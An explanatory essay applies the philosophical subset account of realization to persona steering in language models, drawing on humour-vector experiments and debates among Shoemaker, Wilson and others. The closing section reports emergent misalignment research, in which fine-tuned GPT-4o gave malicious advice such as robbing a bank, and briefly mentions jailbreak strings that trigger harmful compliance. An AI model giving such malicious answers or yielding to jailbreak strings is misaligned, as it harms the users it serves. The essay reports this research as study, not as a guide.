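# The subset account of realization and the side effects of persona steering

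## Characters, realization and persona vectors

The subset account of realization is a theory in the philosophy of mind about how a thing can have one property by having another, as a person may be in pain by having certain nerve fibres fire. Persona steering is a machine learning technique in which an engineer adds a vector, a long list of numbers, to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, so that its replies take on a trait such as humour, flattery or malice. Together they raise the question of whether, when a vector makes a model write like a humorous character, the state it produces realizes that character in the sense in which the firing of nerve fibres realizes pain. No published work appears to address this question, so no answer to it should be attributed to the philosophers and engineers cited here.

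### A vector for humour

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) made a humour vector by comparing the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, under joking and serious instructions. They then asked the model how to recycle household items properly while adding the vector at several strengths (the strength is the number that multiplies the vector). A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every reply from 0 to 100 for humour and for coherence, meaning how clear and unconfused the reply was.

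| Multiplier | Humour | Coherence | The reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | A usable recycling list with a joke for each item |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | Riffs on Bruce Willis and Tony Stark, with some advice left |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | Scraps of banter about diaries and bottles |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | Broken sentences full of "like" and "totally" |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | Little except the word "like" |

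The starting point in the first row already reflects an instruction to be funny, which Izawa and colleagues put in the model's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's question). The vector therefore had little humour left to add. Its largest gain was 3.3 points, which came with a drop of almost 33 points in coherence. Each row also shows a single reply. When the model is instructed to be serious, the vector has more room to add humour, but the humour they could get from it while keeping coherence at 80 or above averaged only 17.8.

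The pattern in the table is typical, though. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on many kinds of persona. The trait was usually strongest at a moderate steering strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance kept falling as the steering strength increased.

The replies also get less formal. At a multiplier of 1, the model writes "gotta" and "no duh". Izawa and colleagues do not measure formality, so this observation rests on reading the samples, but there are two reasons to expect it. First, one of the five pairs of instructions behind the vector contrasts a stand-up comedian with a professional assistant, and the two differ in more than their jokes. Second, steering affects style quite generally. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models along eleven behaviours, from wealth-seeking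 to conscientiousness, and scored the text on 15 dimensions, including formality. They found statistically significant shifts in 424 of 495 tests. Humour was not one of the eleven behaviours, and with up to a thousand questions per behaviour, even a small shift can be statistically significant.

### Having one property by having another

Philosophers usually explain realization with the example of pain. In Towl's *The Subset View of Realization*, an unpublished survey of the account's problems, tissue damage causes pain, and pain causes wincing and an effort to get away from whatever hurts. In human beings, the firing of C-fibres, a type of thin nerve fibre, has these causes and effects. So a person is in pain simply by having C-fibres that fire.

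A causal power is what a property enables its bearer to bring about in given circumstances. A frying pan's heat enables it to melt butter and to burn the hand of someone who grabs it. The pan can also break a toe, but that power comes from its weight, and the pan would have it even when cold. A hot pan has the power to melt butter even when it is empty, because it would melt butter if some were put in it.

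C-fibre firing has powers unrelated to pain. It can send a current into an electrode, in Towl's example, or cause a cell body to take up a biological tracer. If a property's powers determine which property it is, then pain and C-fibre firing are different properties, even though a person has pain by having C-fibre firing.

Another reason to distinguish pain from C-fibre firing is that creatures with a different build may be in pain without C-fibres. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that different systems can have the same property in different ways. Towl argues that realized properties are needed to explain what such systems have in common. C-fibres are enough to explain why one patient winces, but to explain why the patient and an animal with very different nerves both pull back from a flame, we have to mention the pain they share.

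The same treatment may apply to humour in language models. In the recycling case, a plain written instruction had made Qwen funny before any vector was applied. Izawa and colleagues also used a separate humour vector to steer Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another company with different weights. If "displaying the humorous character" names one property in all of these runs, the runs have it in different ways.

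### Characters, models and conversations

A character is a stable, recognizable profile of dispositions that a language model can display, such as how it would answer an insult, what it would refuse, and whether it would make a pun. The helpful assistant that most people know from chat products is one example. The persona selection model is an account of where these profiles come from. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe it in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, and claim no originality for it.

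Training a language model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how text continues, using a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know. Over enough text, on this account, the model becomes able to simulate a very large cast of real people, fictional figures and machines. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and a speaker labelled the Assistant to make helpful and accurate replies more probable. It refines one character from the existing cast rather than building the Assistant from nothing, and the model then displays that character by default.

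This account would explain some odd behaviour. A Claude model, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people, as one would expect if the training had favoured characters who plant flaws in code on purpose. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, particularly whether a model might have goals of its own behind the characters it displays.

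*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes a model from a virtual instance. The model is the function that an architecture and a set of weights fix, and it stays the same whatever anyone types into it. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on a single conversation, even if one turn runs on a server in New York and the next in Texas. A character differs from both, since one conversation can shift from the assistant to another character, and the same character appears in thousands of conversations at once.

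Beckmann and Butlin draw these distinctions to ask which of these things, if any, is a mind. Realization requires a bearer, a single thing that has both the realizing property and the realized one, whether or not that thing is a mind. The virtual instance seems the best candidate, because steering changes the activations of a particular run and leaves the weights alone. The instance has the altered activations, and it either displays the humorous character or doesn't. An actor can play a drunk without being drunk, so "displays" is a safer verb than "has", whether or not characters are real.

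Engineers use these words more loosely. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that nobody has defined "persona" precisely and that recent work uses it interchangeably with trait, role and character. This matters for humour. Izawa and colleagues define their humorous persona as a single trait, the tendency to use playful, light-hearted or witty language to entertain or amuse. A comedian also has favourite subjects, a rhythm and some sense of when to stop.

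### Tokens, layers and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector that passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block called the multi-layer perceptron processes the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

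Directions in the space of these vectors often stand for something, which researchers call a feature. The further a vector lies along a direction, the more strongly that feature is present. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries the feature for "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The perceptron blocks combine this with the feature for "Jordan" into a feature for the player and add another for playing basketball, and the model predicts "basketball".

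A persona vector is a direction of this kind for a character trait, and steering adds a multiple of it to the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues did this at layer 20, for every token of the reply. All later layers then work from the altered sum, which also contains what earlier layers added about recycling, grammar and the user's question. It is therefore less surprising that steering toward humour disturbs other things.

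Persona vectors can also test what the persona selection model implies about timing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, and found usable ones after 0.22% of the training. Early vectors still steered the finished chat model, which suggests that post-training works with existing directions. The result is weakest for humour, the trait at issue in the recycling case. Humour barely emerged by the end of OLMo's pre-training, though it emerged more clearly in a second model, Apertus-8B.

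The early vectors are also very different from the late ones. At the start, their cosine similarity to the final version was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), yet they could still bring out the trait. That looks like multiple realizability inside a single model, unless the part that the directions share produces the whole effect.

### Why the side effects matter

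A side effect of steering is any change it causes other than the change in the target trait. On the subset account, a realizer must have every causal power of the property it realizes, but it may also have others. C-fibre firing, for example, realizes pain even though it has the extra power to drive electrodes. A side effect therefore counts against realization only if it reveals a missing power, which the character has and the steered state lacks, rather than an extra power, which the steered state has and the character lacks.

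Sorting them is hard because it depends on how the character is defined. If a humorous character is simply one disposed to amuse, then an informal tone is an extra, since a deadpan humorist can amuse without slang. If the character is closer to a stand-up comedian, slang may belong to the profile, and a state that didn't produce it would lack part of that profile.

The garbled replies are also difficult because they can be interpreted in two ways. At a multiplier of 2.5, the judge model still gave a humour score of 55.9 to text that consists mostly of the word "like". One may say that this state has lost a power that any humorous character has, the power to make a joke a reader can follow. But one may also say that the state still has this power and that steering has wrecked the conditions for using it, much as a gagged person can be in pain without crying out.

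Marks and colleagues lean toward the second sort of explanation for some other failures. When a model ranks 9.11 as greater than 9.9, or complies with a harmful request because of a meaningless string of characters, they blame how the model renders the character rather than the character itself. They suggest that the strings work roughly like getting the author of a story drunk. Whether this explanation also applies to steering depends on how much working machinery a character's powers may presuppose. It may also depend on the multiplier. The states at 1 and at 2.5 come from the same vector, but it could be that only the first realizes the humorous character.

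## What the subset account requires

Sydney Shoemaker, Jessica Wilson and Lenny Clapp each published a version of the subset account between 1999 and 2001. They agree that a realized property has no powers beyond those of its realizer, but differ over what a power is and how to count powers. Some of these differences affect what an experiment on a steered model could show. All three defined realization in terms of powers because they wanted to solve the same problem about the mind.

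### The causal exclusion problem

Suppose a thirsty person reaches for a glass of water. The thirst seems to have caused the reaching. But the reaching is a bodily movement, so presumably it also has a complete physical cause, running from the brain along the nerves to the muscles. If the brain state was enough to move the arm, it is hard to see how the thirst contributed.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this worry famous. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, sets it out as five claims that cannot all be true:

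- Mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
- Mental events cause things, including physical things, and sometimes do so because of their mental properties.
- Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
- An event with several sufficient causes is overdetermined, unless one of those causes brought about another.
- The effects of mental causes are not routinely overdetermined.

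In the standard case of overdetermination, two children throw rocks at a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Overdetermination happens occasionally, but it would be odd if it happened every time someone reached for a drink.

Most familiar positions in the philosophy of mind give up one of these claims. According to Wilson's *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024), eliminativists deny that mental states exist, epiphenomenalists deny that mental states cause anything, and reductive physicalists, such as Kim, say that the thirst is the brain state. Wilson sees only two ways to keep thirst real, dependent on the brain, distinct from the brain state and able to cause things. One is to give thirst a new power over matter, so that some physical effects have no sufficient physical cause. The other is to accept that the thirst and the brain state both cause the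 reaching, and to explain why this is unlike two rocks hitting a window. The subset account offers an explanation of this second kind.

Kim supplied the main idea of the subset account, though he took it to support reduction rather than undermine it. According to his causal inheritance principle, when a physical property realizes a mental property on some occasion, the causal powers of that instance of the mental property are identical with those of the physical property. But in one statement of the principle, which Towl quotes, Kim adds in brackets that the mental powers are "perhaps, a subset" of the physical ones. The subset account more or less develops this qualification. If thirst has only some of the brain state's powers, the two are different properties. They still do not compete, because the power that moves the arm belongs to both.

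The same puzzle arises for a language model. The last layer's activations are enough to fix the probability of every possible next token, so one may wonder what a humorous character could add.

### Three versions of the account

In 2001, Shoemaker held that property X realizes property Y if the powers that Y gives its bearer are a subset of the powers that X gives it. He made an exception for cases in which X is a conjunction that contains Y. Pineda and Vicente, in *Shoemaker's analysis of realization*, quote this definition along with his remark that if several different properties can realize Y, then Y's powers are a proper subset of the powers of each. "Proper" means that each of those properties gives at least one power that Y does not. Without that word, X and Y could have exactly the same powers, because every set is a subset of itself.

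Baysan (2016), in *An argument for power inheritance*, reports that Shoemaker, Wilson and Clapp all have proper subsets in mind, whereas Kim's principle in its usual form allows a realized property to have all the powers of its realizer. Baysan also reports that the three versions assume different amounts of theory about properties. Clapp presents his as an extension of dispositionalism, the view that a property gives its bearers the same powers in every possible world. Shoemaker also held that view but tried to keep his account of realization separate from it, though Baysan thinks the two remain closely linked. Wilson's version is compatible with any theory of properties on which what a thing can do depends somehow on its properties.

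Wilson now calls the relation "weak emergence". A higher-level feature is weakly emergent if, at a given time, it depends on a lower-level feature and has a non-empty proper subset of that feature's token powers. Without "non-empty", a property with no powers would qualify, because the empty set is a subset of every set. A token is a particular instance of a type. The power to melt butter is a type shared by every hot pan, and the power that one pan has this morning is a token of it.

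Tokens matter because sharing types of powers does not solve the exclusion problem. Bennett imagines the two children throwing indistinguishable rocks in the same way at almost the same spot. The throws share nearly all their types of powers, yet they still overdetermine the breaking of the window. Having fewer powers doesn't help either. A rock has fewer powers than a phone of the same size, since only the phone can order a taxi, but throwing both can still overdetermine the breaking of a window. Sharing the same token power does help. If two people pay a bridge toll with a single five-dollar bill from their shared piggy bank, they have not paid twice.

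No experiment on a language model could establish that two powers are the same token. An experiment might show that a steered run can answer an insult with a joke, but not that this ability and the humorous character's ability are one token rather than two of the same type. A missing power still counts against realization, whichever version of the account one prefers, because a run that has no power of a certain type has no token of that type either.

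### Causes and conjunctions

Shoemaker complicated the account in his book *Physical Realization* (2007) by defining realization in terms of two kinds of causal features. A property's forward-looking features concern what having the property can cause, and its backward-looking features concern what can cause a thing to have it. The realized property's forward-looking features must be a subset of the realizer's, but the realizer's backward-looking features must be a subset of the realized property's.

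Scarlet is a shade of red, so whatever turns a wall scarlet also turns it red, but a wall can become red without becoming scarlet. Red therefore has more possible causes than scarlet does. Similarly, if activity along a humour direction realizes the humorous character, whatever causes that activity should also bring out the character, but other causes may bring it out without changing activity along the direction.

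Pineda and Vicente trace the extra clause to an objection by Richard Boyd. Two substances might have all the same effects and still differ because one comes from combining A with B and the other from combining C with D. If so, a property's effects alone do not determine which property it is.

The clause had a serious flaw. Pineda and Vicente credit Brian McLaughlin with identifying it, and *Physical Realization*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains it at length. A realizer is supposed to be sufficient for what it realizes, so if C-fibre firing realizes pain, anyone whose C-fibres fire is in pain. But if the full range of pain's possible causes, including those that work through other kinds of nerve, is part of what makes it pain, then C-fibre firing does not guarantee pain, because it has only some of those causes. Pineda and Vicente compare this to a set of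 books, which can include philosophy without including all of the humanities.

Shoemaker accepted the objection and went back to forward-looking features alone. Shoemaker (2011) describes *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity* as partly a correction of his earlier work. He later answered Boyd that two substances with all the same effects could not break down into different ingredients, because breaking down is itself an effect. It therefore seems best to judge a persona vector by what the steered state can do. The state's causes may still be useful evidence, but they are not part of the condition.

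The exception for conjunctions has also caused difficulty. Being red and square seems to have every power of being red, and more, so it would realize being red. Shoemaker thought any definition obviously had to avoid this result, since nothing is red by being red and square. In 2001 he ruled such cases out by stipulation. By 2007 he wanted to readmit a few, because he thought scarlet might be a conjunction of red and a further restriction on the light a surface reflects, and scarlet ought to realize red. He proposed that a conjunction may realize one of its parts if the other part narrows the ways in which the first part's powers can be exercised.

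According to the review, this proposal undermines the subset condition. If the added restriction narrows what red things can do, red has some powers that scarlet lacks, so red's powers are not a subset of scarlet's. Wilson mentions two simpler solutions. One is to exclude conjunctions by stipulation. The other, which she credits to Baysan, is to rely on the requirement that the realized property depend on its realizer. Redness does not depend on being red and square, because redness is more basic. The problem with conjunctions would arise for a persona vector if "active along the humour direction" turned out to mean something like "humorous and informal".

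### Conditional powers

Most of what a thing can do depends on several of its properties at once. Knife shape alone doesn't enable a thing to cut wood, because a knife-shaped piece of butter can't do it. Shoemaker instead said that knife shape gives a thing the conditional power to cut wood if it is also made of steel. Gibb, in *The Entailment Problem and the Subset Account of Property Realization*, adds more examples, such as the power to leave a knife-shaped dent in wax if made of wood. A complete list of these conditional powers would cover every combination of properties that a knife-shaped thing could have. Two conditional powers are the same only if both the power and the conditions are the same.

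Mental properties work this way too. In Shoemaker's example, the belief that it is raining gives someone the power to take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep off rain. Similarly, activity along a humour direction may enable a run to make a pun about recycling, but only if the run also represents the user's question and the later layers can still turn both into sentences.

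These conditions have to be fairly general. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers a creature in which one physical state realizes the belief about rain and works together with particular physical states that realize the desire and the other belief. A creature with a different build would have different physical states throughout. If the belief's powers include what it does in combination with the first creature's states, no state of the second creature could have all those powers, so the second creature could not believe that it is raining. Similarly, if the list of humour's powers mentioned Qwen's later layers, no state of Llama could realize humour. A condition such as "in a model that can follow the question" avoids this problem, but it is vague.

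If the garbled replies at high multipliers hide an intact power to joke, it is only the conditional power to joke if the text is coherent. Gibb's discussion suggests some caution about conditional powers. She denies that being knife-shaped and made of butter gives anything the power, if made of steel, to cut wood, since nothing can be butter and steel at once. Shoemaker replied in correspondence that the butter knife does have this power but could never use it. Gibb answers that, on the standard logic of such conditionals, anything follows from an impossible condition, so the butter knife would also have the power, if made of steel, to make wood explode.

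The case for a hidden power is slightly stronger in steering than in the butter knife example, because a repair to the later layers might conceivably make the text coherent while leaving the direction just as active, whereas butter can't be steel in any sense. But someone who says the garbled run has a hidden power to joke should be able to say what change would make the model joke.

The butter knife also shows that a combined property can lack some of the powers of its parts. Gibb points out that Shoemaker and others take it to have them all, but being knife-shaped and made of butter lacks a power that being knife-shaped has. The review makes the same point with a match, which can light when struck, but not if it is also wet. A larger multiplier may therefore take powers away, so one can't assume that a strongly steered state keeps all the powers of a weakly steered one.

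### One bearer for both properties

In Shoemaker's basic definition, the realizer and the realized property must belong to the same object. (He allowed a variant for objects that coincide, as he thought a person and the person's body do.) Baysan starts from this same-object requirement and argues for the subset condition without relying on the exclusion problem.

The argument starts from the observation that properties don't literally do anything. A knife cuts bread, but its shape doesn't. Baysan suggests that saying a property has a power means that the laws of nature guarantee the power to everything with that property. The definition has to mention laws because everything with a property could share a power by coincidence. If the only yellow thing left in the world were a mustard bottle, every yellow thing could squirt mustard, but squirting mustard wouldn't be a power of yellowness.

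Suppose that C-fibre firing realizes pain, so that by law everything with C-fibre firing is in pain, and that everything in pain has the power to cry. Then everything with C-fibre firing has the power to cry, which means that this power is among the powers of C-fibre firing. The same reasoning applies to any power of any realized property, so the powers of a realized property are always a subset of its realizer's powers. This gives even readers with no interest in how thirst causes arm movements a reason to accept the condition.

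In persona steering, the proposed realizer is a running model's property of being active along the persona vector's direction. The proposed realized property is being in the humorous character. Both are properties of the run, or what Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. The persona vector is not itself the realizer, because it is only a list of numbers and can be stored on a disk without any model running.

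The realizer must also include some of its surroundings. Baysan uses Shoemaker's example of C-fibres firing in a Petri dish, where presumably nothing is in pain, to conclude that the realizer of pain has to include some background conditions. Activations copied into a spreadsheet lack such conditions too, so the realizer should be activity along the direction in a model whose other parts are working. But if the background includes the model's entire state, the subset condition is much easier to meet and the vector itself does little to explain the character.

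Carl Gillett thinks the one-object picture is mistaken. On his view, as Baysan describes it, realization usually connects properties of parts with properties of the whole. Parts and wholes have different powers, so there is no reason to expect the powers of one to include those of the other. Language models seem to fit this description rather well. The activations at a single token can change what later layers compute, but telling a three-sentence joke takes a whole run.

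Wilson's version suggests a reply. The lower-level feature in her definition belongs to a whole arrangement of parts, not to any one part. For example, a person has the property of having C-fibres that fire, and a run has the property of having activations that lie far along a certain direction. So we can always find a property of the whole to compare with the character. Wilson also suspects that accounts based on mechanisms, including Gillett's, either fail to make the higher-level property distinct and effective in its own right or impose the subset condition anyway.

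Gillett still seems right that the comparison leaves something out, because we could know that a run has all the powers of a comedian without knowing how its layers and attention steps work together to produce a punchline. The subset condition is therefore more useful for checking a claim of realization than for explaining how the realization works.

### Counting a power twice

If C-fibre firing and pain each enable a person to wince, the person may seem to have the same power twice. Philosophers including Paul Audi and Robert Schroer have raised this double-counting objection. Towl answers that there is only one token power, which the person has in virtue of both properties.

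But if C-fibre firing already accounts for the power, Occam's razor would seem to favour dropping pain. Towl responds by appealing again to multiple realizability. Wilson adds that if a thirsty person's thirst had had a slightly different physical basis, the person would still have reached for the drink. The reaching depends on the thirst and not on the finer details of the brain state, so thirst can be a distinctive cause precisely because it has fewer powers than the brain state.

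Shoemaker's illustration is a firing squad that fires a salvo at Smith, in which only Jones's bullet hits him. We can say that the salvo killed Smith and that Jones's shot killed him, and nobody thinks he died of two causes. Pineda and Vicente, drawing on Audi and on a paper by Morris, object that the salvo killed Smith only because Jones's shot did, so the effect of the whole depends on the part. If pain is the part and C-fibre firing the whole, some of the effects of C-fibre firing would depend on pain, and physicalists want the dependence to go the other way.

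Pineda and Vicente conclude that one property's powers being a subset of another's does not establish which property depends on which. This seems correct. Wilson requires dependence as a separate condition, and Baysan says that the subset condition is not sufficient for realization. So even if a persona direction passed the subset test, we could still need a further argument before calling it a realizer.

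Bennett objects that the solution assumes more than it appears to. It works only if token powers are things we can count and tell apart, and she finds it hard not to picture them as pebbles in a bucket. It also doesn't show that mental states have any powers, because Wilson's definition just stipulates that weakly emergent features do. Bennett thinks defenders of the account should admit to these assumptions, but she doesn't claim that they are too much to accept.

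She also proposes a less demanding solution, on which two causes overdetermine an effect only if each would have produced it without the other. If the brain state necessitates the thirst, we cannot sensibly ask what the brain state would have done without the thirst, so the two do not meet this condition.

Replying to critics in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) rejects the simpler solution with a variation on the rock-throwing example. In her version, the two children have agreed that neither will throw unless the other does. Neither rock would have hit the window without the other, yet the two throws clearly overdetermine the breaking.

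Wilson says that talk of powers is shorthand for what a feature contributes to an effect. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass, and anyone who accepts this accepts powers in her sense. Even someone who thinks causation is only regularity can say that two regularities overlap in a particular case. On her account, the thirst and the brain state both cause the reaching and their contributions overlap, so she denies that a shared power is its one real cause.

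This is a fair defence of the claim that powers need not be strange objects, but it is less helpful on how to count them. Perhaps nobody needs to count the powers of thirst. But anyone checking whether a steered run has all of a character's powers has to decide whether punning is one power or every pun is a separate one.

### The four possible results of a test

Towl illustrates the account with a physical property that has six powers, A to F, and a mental property that has only E and F. We can fill in the letters for a model that is active along a humour direction. These powers are invented for illustration:

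- A: to write "gotta" for "have to"
- B: to bring film stars into advice about bottles
- C: to leave a step out of the advice
- D: to move the needle of an instrument that measures activity along the direction
- E: to make a pun on a word in the user's question
- F: to answer an insult with a joke

Suppose that the humorous character consists of E and F. A comparison of the two lists could then come out in four ways.

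| Powers of the active direction | Powers of the character | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | E, F | Extra powers: the subset condition holds |
| A, B, C, D, E | E, F | Missing power: the condition fails |
| E, F | E, F | Identical sets: probably one property with two names |
| A, B, C, D, E, F | E, F and perhaps something unlisted | The direction is active and the character is absent: the direction does not suffice |

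Extra powers don't prevent realization, so a model that says "gotta" and doesn't mention rinsing the bottles can still be in the humorous character. This creates a problem, because any arbitrary subset of the six powers would pass the same test.

The subset condition fails if the character has even one power that the direction lacks. On Wilson's scheme, a feature is strongly emergent if it has a power that its entire physical basis lacks. Strong emergence would be extraordinary in a chatbot, so the sensible conclusion would be that the direction is too small a part of the model's state. The model's activations might still realize the character in some other way. A larger property, such as activity along several directions at once, might have both E and F, which would make it a better candidate for the realizer.

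If the two sets of powers were identical, it would be natural to identify being in the humorous character with being active along the direction. Shoemaker counted properties as identical when they give their bearers the same conditional powers. Wilson likewise denies that there is a distinct higher-level cause when all the token powers coincide. The side effects of steering make it unlikely that the two sets are identical. The two properties would also be distinct if even one run were in the humorous character while the direction was inactive.

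The last row of the table describes a case that seems impossible. If being in the character consists in having E and F, then a run with all six powers is in the character. So if we found the direction active and the character plainly absent, at least one of our assumptions would be wrong. The character might include a power that we forgot to list and that the direction lacks. The background conditions might have changed, as they do for C-fibres in a Petri dish. Or being in a character might involve more than having certain powers, in which case no list of powers could show that the direction is enough.

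## How a persona vector is made and how it acts

Whether steering gives a run extra powers or takes some away depends partly on what the vector contains. Engineers usually make a persona vector by comparing a model's activations in replies that display a character with its activations in replies that don't. Anything else that regularly differs between the two sets of replies ends up in the vector too.

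### Subtracting one average from another

Izawa and colleagues begin with five pairs of system prompts for each trait. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other rules it out. In one pair for humour, the first prompt asks for jokes, puns and playful language, and the second asks for a straightforward and serious style. In another, the first tells the model to be funny even if that makes it less efficient, and the second tells it to put clarity and directness first. The humorous prompts also begin by telling the model that it is a humorous assistant, and the serious ones that it is a helpful assistant, so the two prompts in a pair always differ in more than humour.

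The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 100 humorous and 100 serious replies. For every reply, Izawa and colleagues record the residual stream at a chosen layer and average it over the reply's tokens. They then average over each set of replies and subtract:

v = (mean of h(x) over T) − (mean of h(x) over N)

Here h(x) is the averaged activation vector for reply x, T is the set of humorous replies and N is the set of serious ones. This method, called difference in means, requires no training.

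Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so whatever the model represents about recycling in general should roughly cancel out. A habit that goes along with joking, such as informality, doesn't cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an informality feature has strength 10 in informal replies and 0 otherwise, and that 80% of the humorous replies and 10% of the serious ones are informal. The feature then averages 8 in the humorous replies and 1 in the serious ones, so subtracting leaves 7 units of informality in the humour vector.

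A different set of prompts would give a different vector. For a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) made vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat from seven kinds of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well overall. So it may be a mistake to look for a single humour direction in a model. As with OLMo's early and late vectors, though, most of the effect may come from the part that the vectors share.

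Braun also found that steering works more reliably when the differences between the two examples in each pair point the same way across pairs. If they don't, the average may not describe any of them well. These tests used questions with two possible answers, so they are weak evidence about long comic replies.

### Adding the vector

To steer, an engineer replaces each activation vector h at the chosen layer with

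h′ = h + αv

where α is the multiplier. A negative multiplier pushes the model away from the trait.

Izawa and colleagues don't rescale v to a standard length, so under a serious prompt, a multiplier of 1 moves the average activation to where it would be under a humorous prompt. In the recycling example, the prompt was already humorous, so a multiplier of 1 pushed the model as far beyond its ordinary joking state as that state is from its serious one, and a multiplier of 2.5 pushed it two and a half times as far. The model was presumably seldom in such a state during training, so it's not very surprising that the later layers produced garbage.

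### What the two scores measure

To test a vector, Izawa and colleagues use 20 new questions with the same ten prompts. The judge model receives the question, the reply and a description of the trait. The final score is the average of the judge model's most probable ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so it can be a decimal such as 87.9.

The judge model is instructed to give a coherence score of 0 only to text that isn't valid English, about 50 to rambling replies, and 100 to replies that show a clear understanding of the question and no signs of confusion. It is also told to ignore whether the answer is correct, so a confident reply could score 100 even if it recommends putting batteries in the paper bin.

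Three people checked the scores by comparing pairs of replies. They agreed with the judge model on 92.8% of the trait comparisons and 91.7% of the coherence comparisons. These comparisons were easy because one reply in each pair scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The trait comparisons also included only replies with coherence of at least 80. The check therefore doesn't support the humour score of 55.9 for the most garbled recycling reply. That score is the main evidence that the garbled state is still humorous, but the judge model may have given it for comic mannerisms rather than comedy.

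### Why a direction needs later layers

A layer "reads" a direction if its output depends on how far the incoming vector lies along it. A persona direction can make text funny only if later layers read it. If we removed every layer of Qwen after layer 20, it would produce no jokes, however far its activations lay along the humour direction. If we replaced those layers with another model's, the same activations might produce unrelated text or noise.

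The direction's powers therefore depend on the layers that follow it. Steering in late layers has essentially no effect, as Beckmann and Butlin note, presumably because too few of the relevant layers remain.

The activity can also affect later tokens. At every layer, a transformer stores information about each token so that attention can retrieve it later. Beckmann and Butlin tested this in Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had drifted into a character that claims to be conscious. They left the text unchanged and edited only the stored activations for the model's earlier turns, shifting them by about 15% along the direction associated with the helpful assistant. They then asked each version ten times who it was. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model called itself a "language model" every time. They describe the result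 as preliminary.

### Three attention heads

An attention step consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head retrieves information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues wanted to know which components put the persona direction there.

They extracted a persona vector at every layer and measured how its direction changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction drifted through the early layers, turned sharply at the attention step of layer 20, and then barely changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, it turned at layer 14. They also steered the output of each attention step and each perceptron block separately, under neutral prompts. Steering increased the traits by a large amount only at the attention steps of these two layers, except that hallucination in Qwen peaked one layer earlier.

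Next, Izawa and colleagues scored each head by how much its contribution pointed along the persona vector of the whole attention step. In each model, the same three heads stood out for all six traits studied, which include malice, flattery, humour and chronic defeatism. They call these heads Style Modulation Heads.

To test whether the heads matter, the researchers silenced high-scoring heads in layers 15, 19 and 20 of Qwen while the system prompt asked for a trait. The trait score fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge stayed stable. Silencing random heads didn't lower the trait score in the same way. Because the experiment silenced heads in all three layers, it doesn't show that three heads alone are responsible for the trait. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers found such heads in several layers, so the result about one layer and three heads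 may hold only for small models.

Even in small models, the heads don't seem to be good candidates for the realizer of a character. If the same three heads are active for both the comedian and the villain, their activity can't be what makes a run humorous; that depends on the direction they write. The heads are better seen as part of how a prompt causes activity along that direction, and the subset condition doesn't include the causes of a state.

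These heads do matter for side effects. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen at them instead of in the residual stream, the average humour they could get with coherence of at least 80 rose from 17.8 to 60.7. So at least some of the loss of coherence isn't a necessary result of making the model funny. They say the difference arises because steering the residual stream amplifies noise unrelated to the persona. Strictly speaking, adding a vector doesn't amplify anything already in the stream, so the noise would have to be in the vector. That is plausible, since a vector taken from the residual stream includes every regular difference between joking and serious replies, whichever component produced it.

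### How training can move a model along a direction

A model can also shift along a persona direction without anyone steering it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned the chat model GPT-4o, training it further on thousands of examples of bad advice in a single area such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

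Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, by accident in models trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues also produced it with reinforcement learning, where a grader rewarded a model for wrong answers but gave it no examples to copy. This result makes it less likely that the models simply pick up a villainous tone from their training examples.

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features. From about 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning. They steered along each one and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour best. The strongest responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o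 produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

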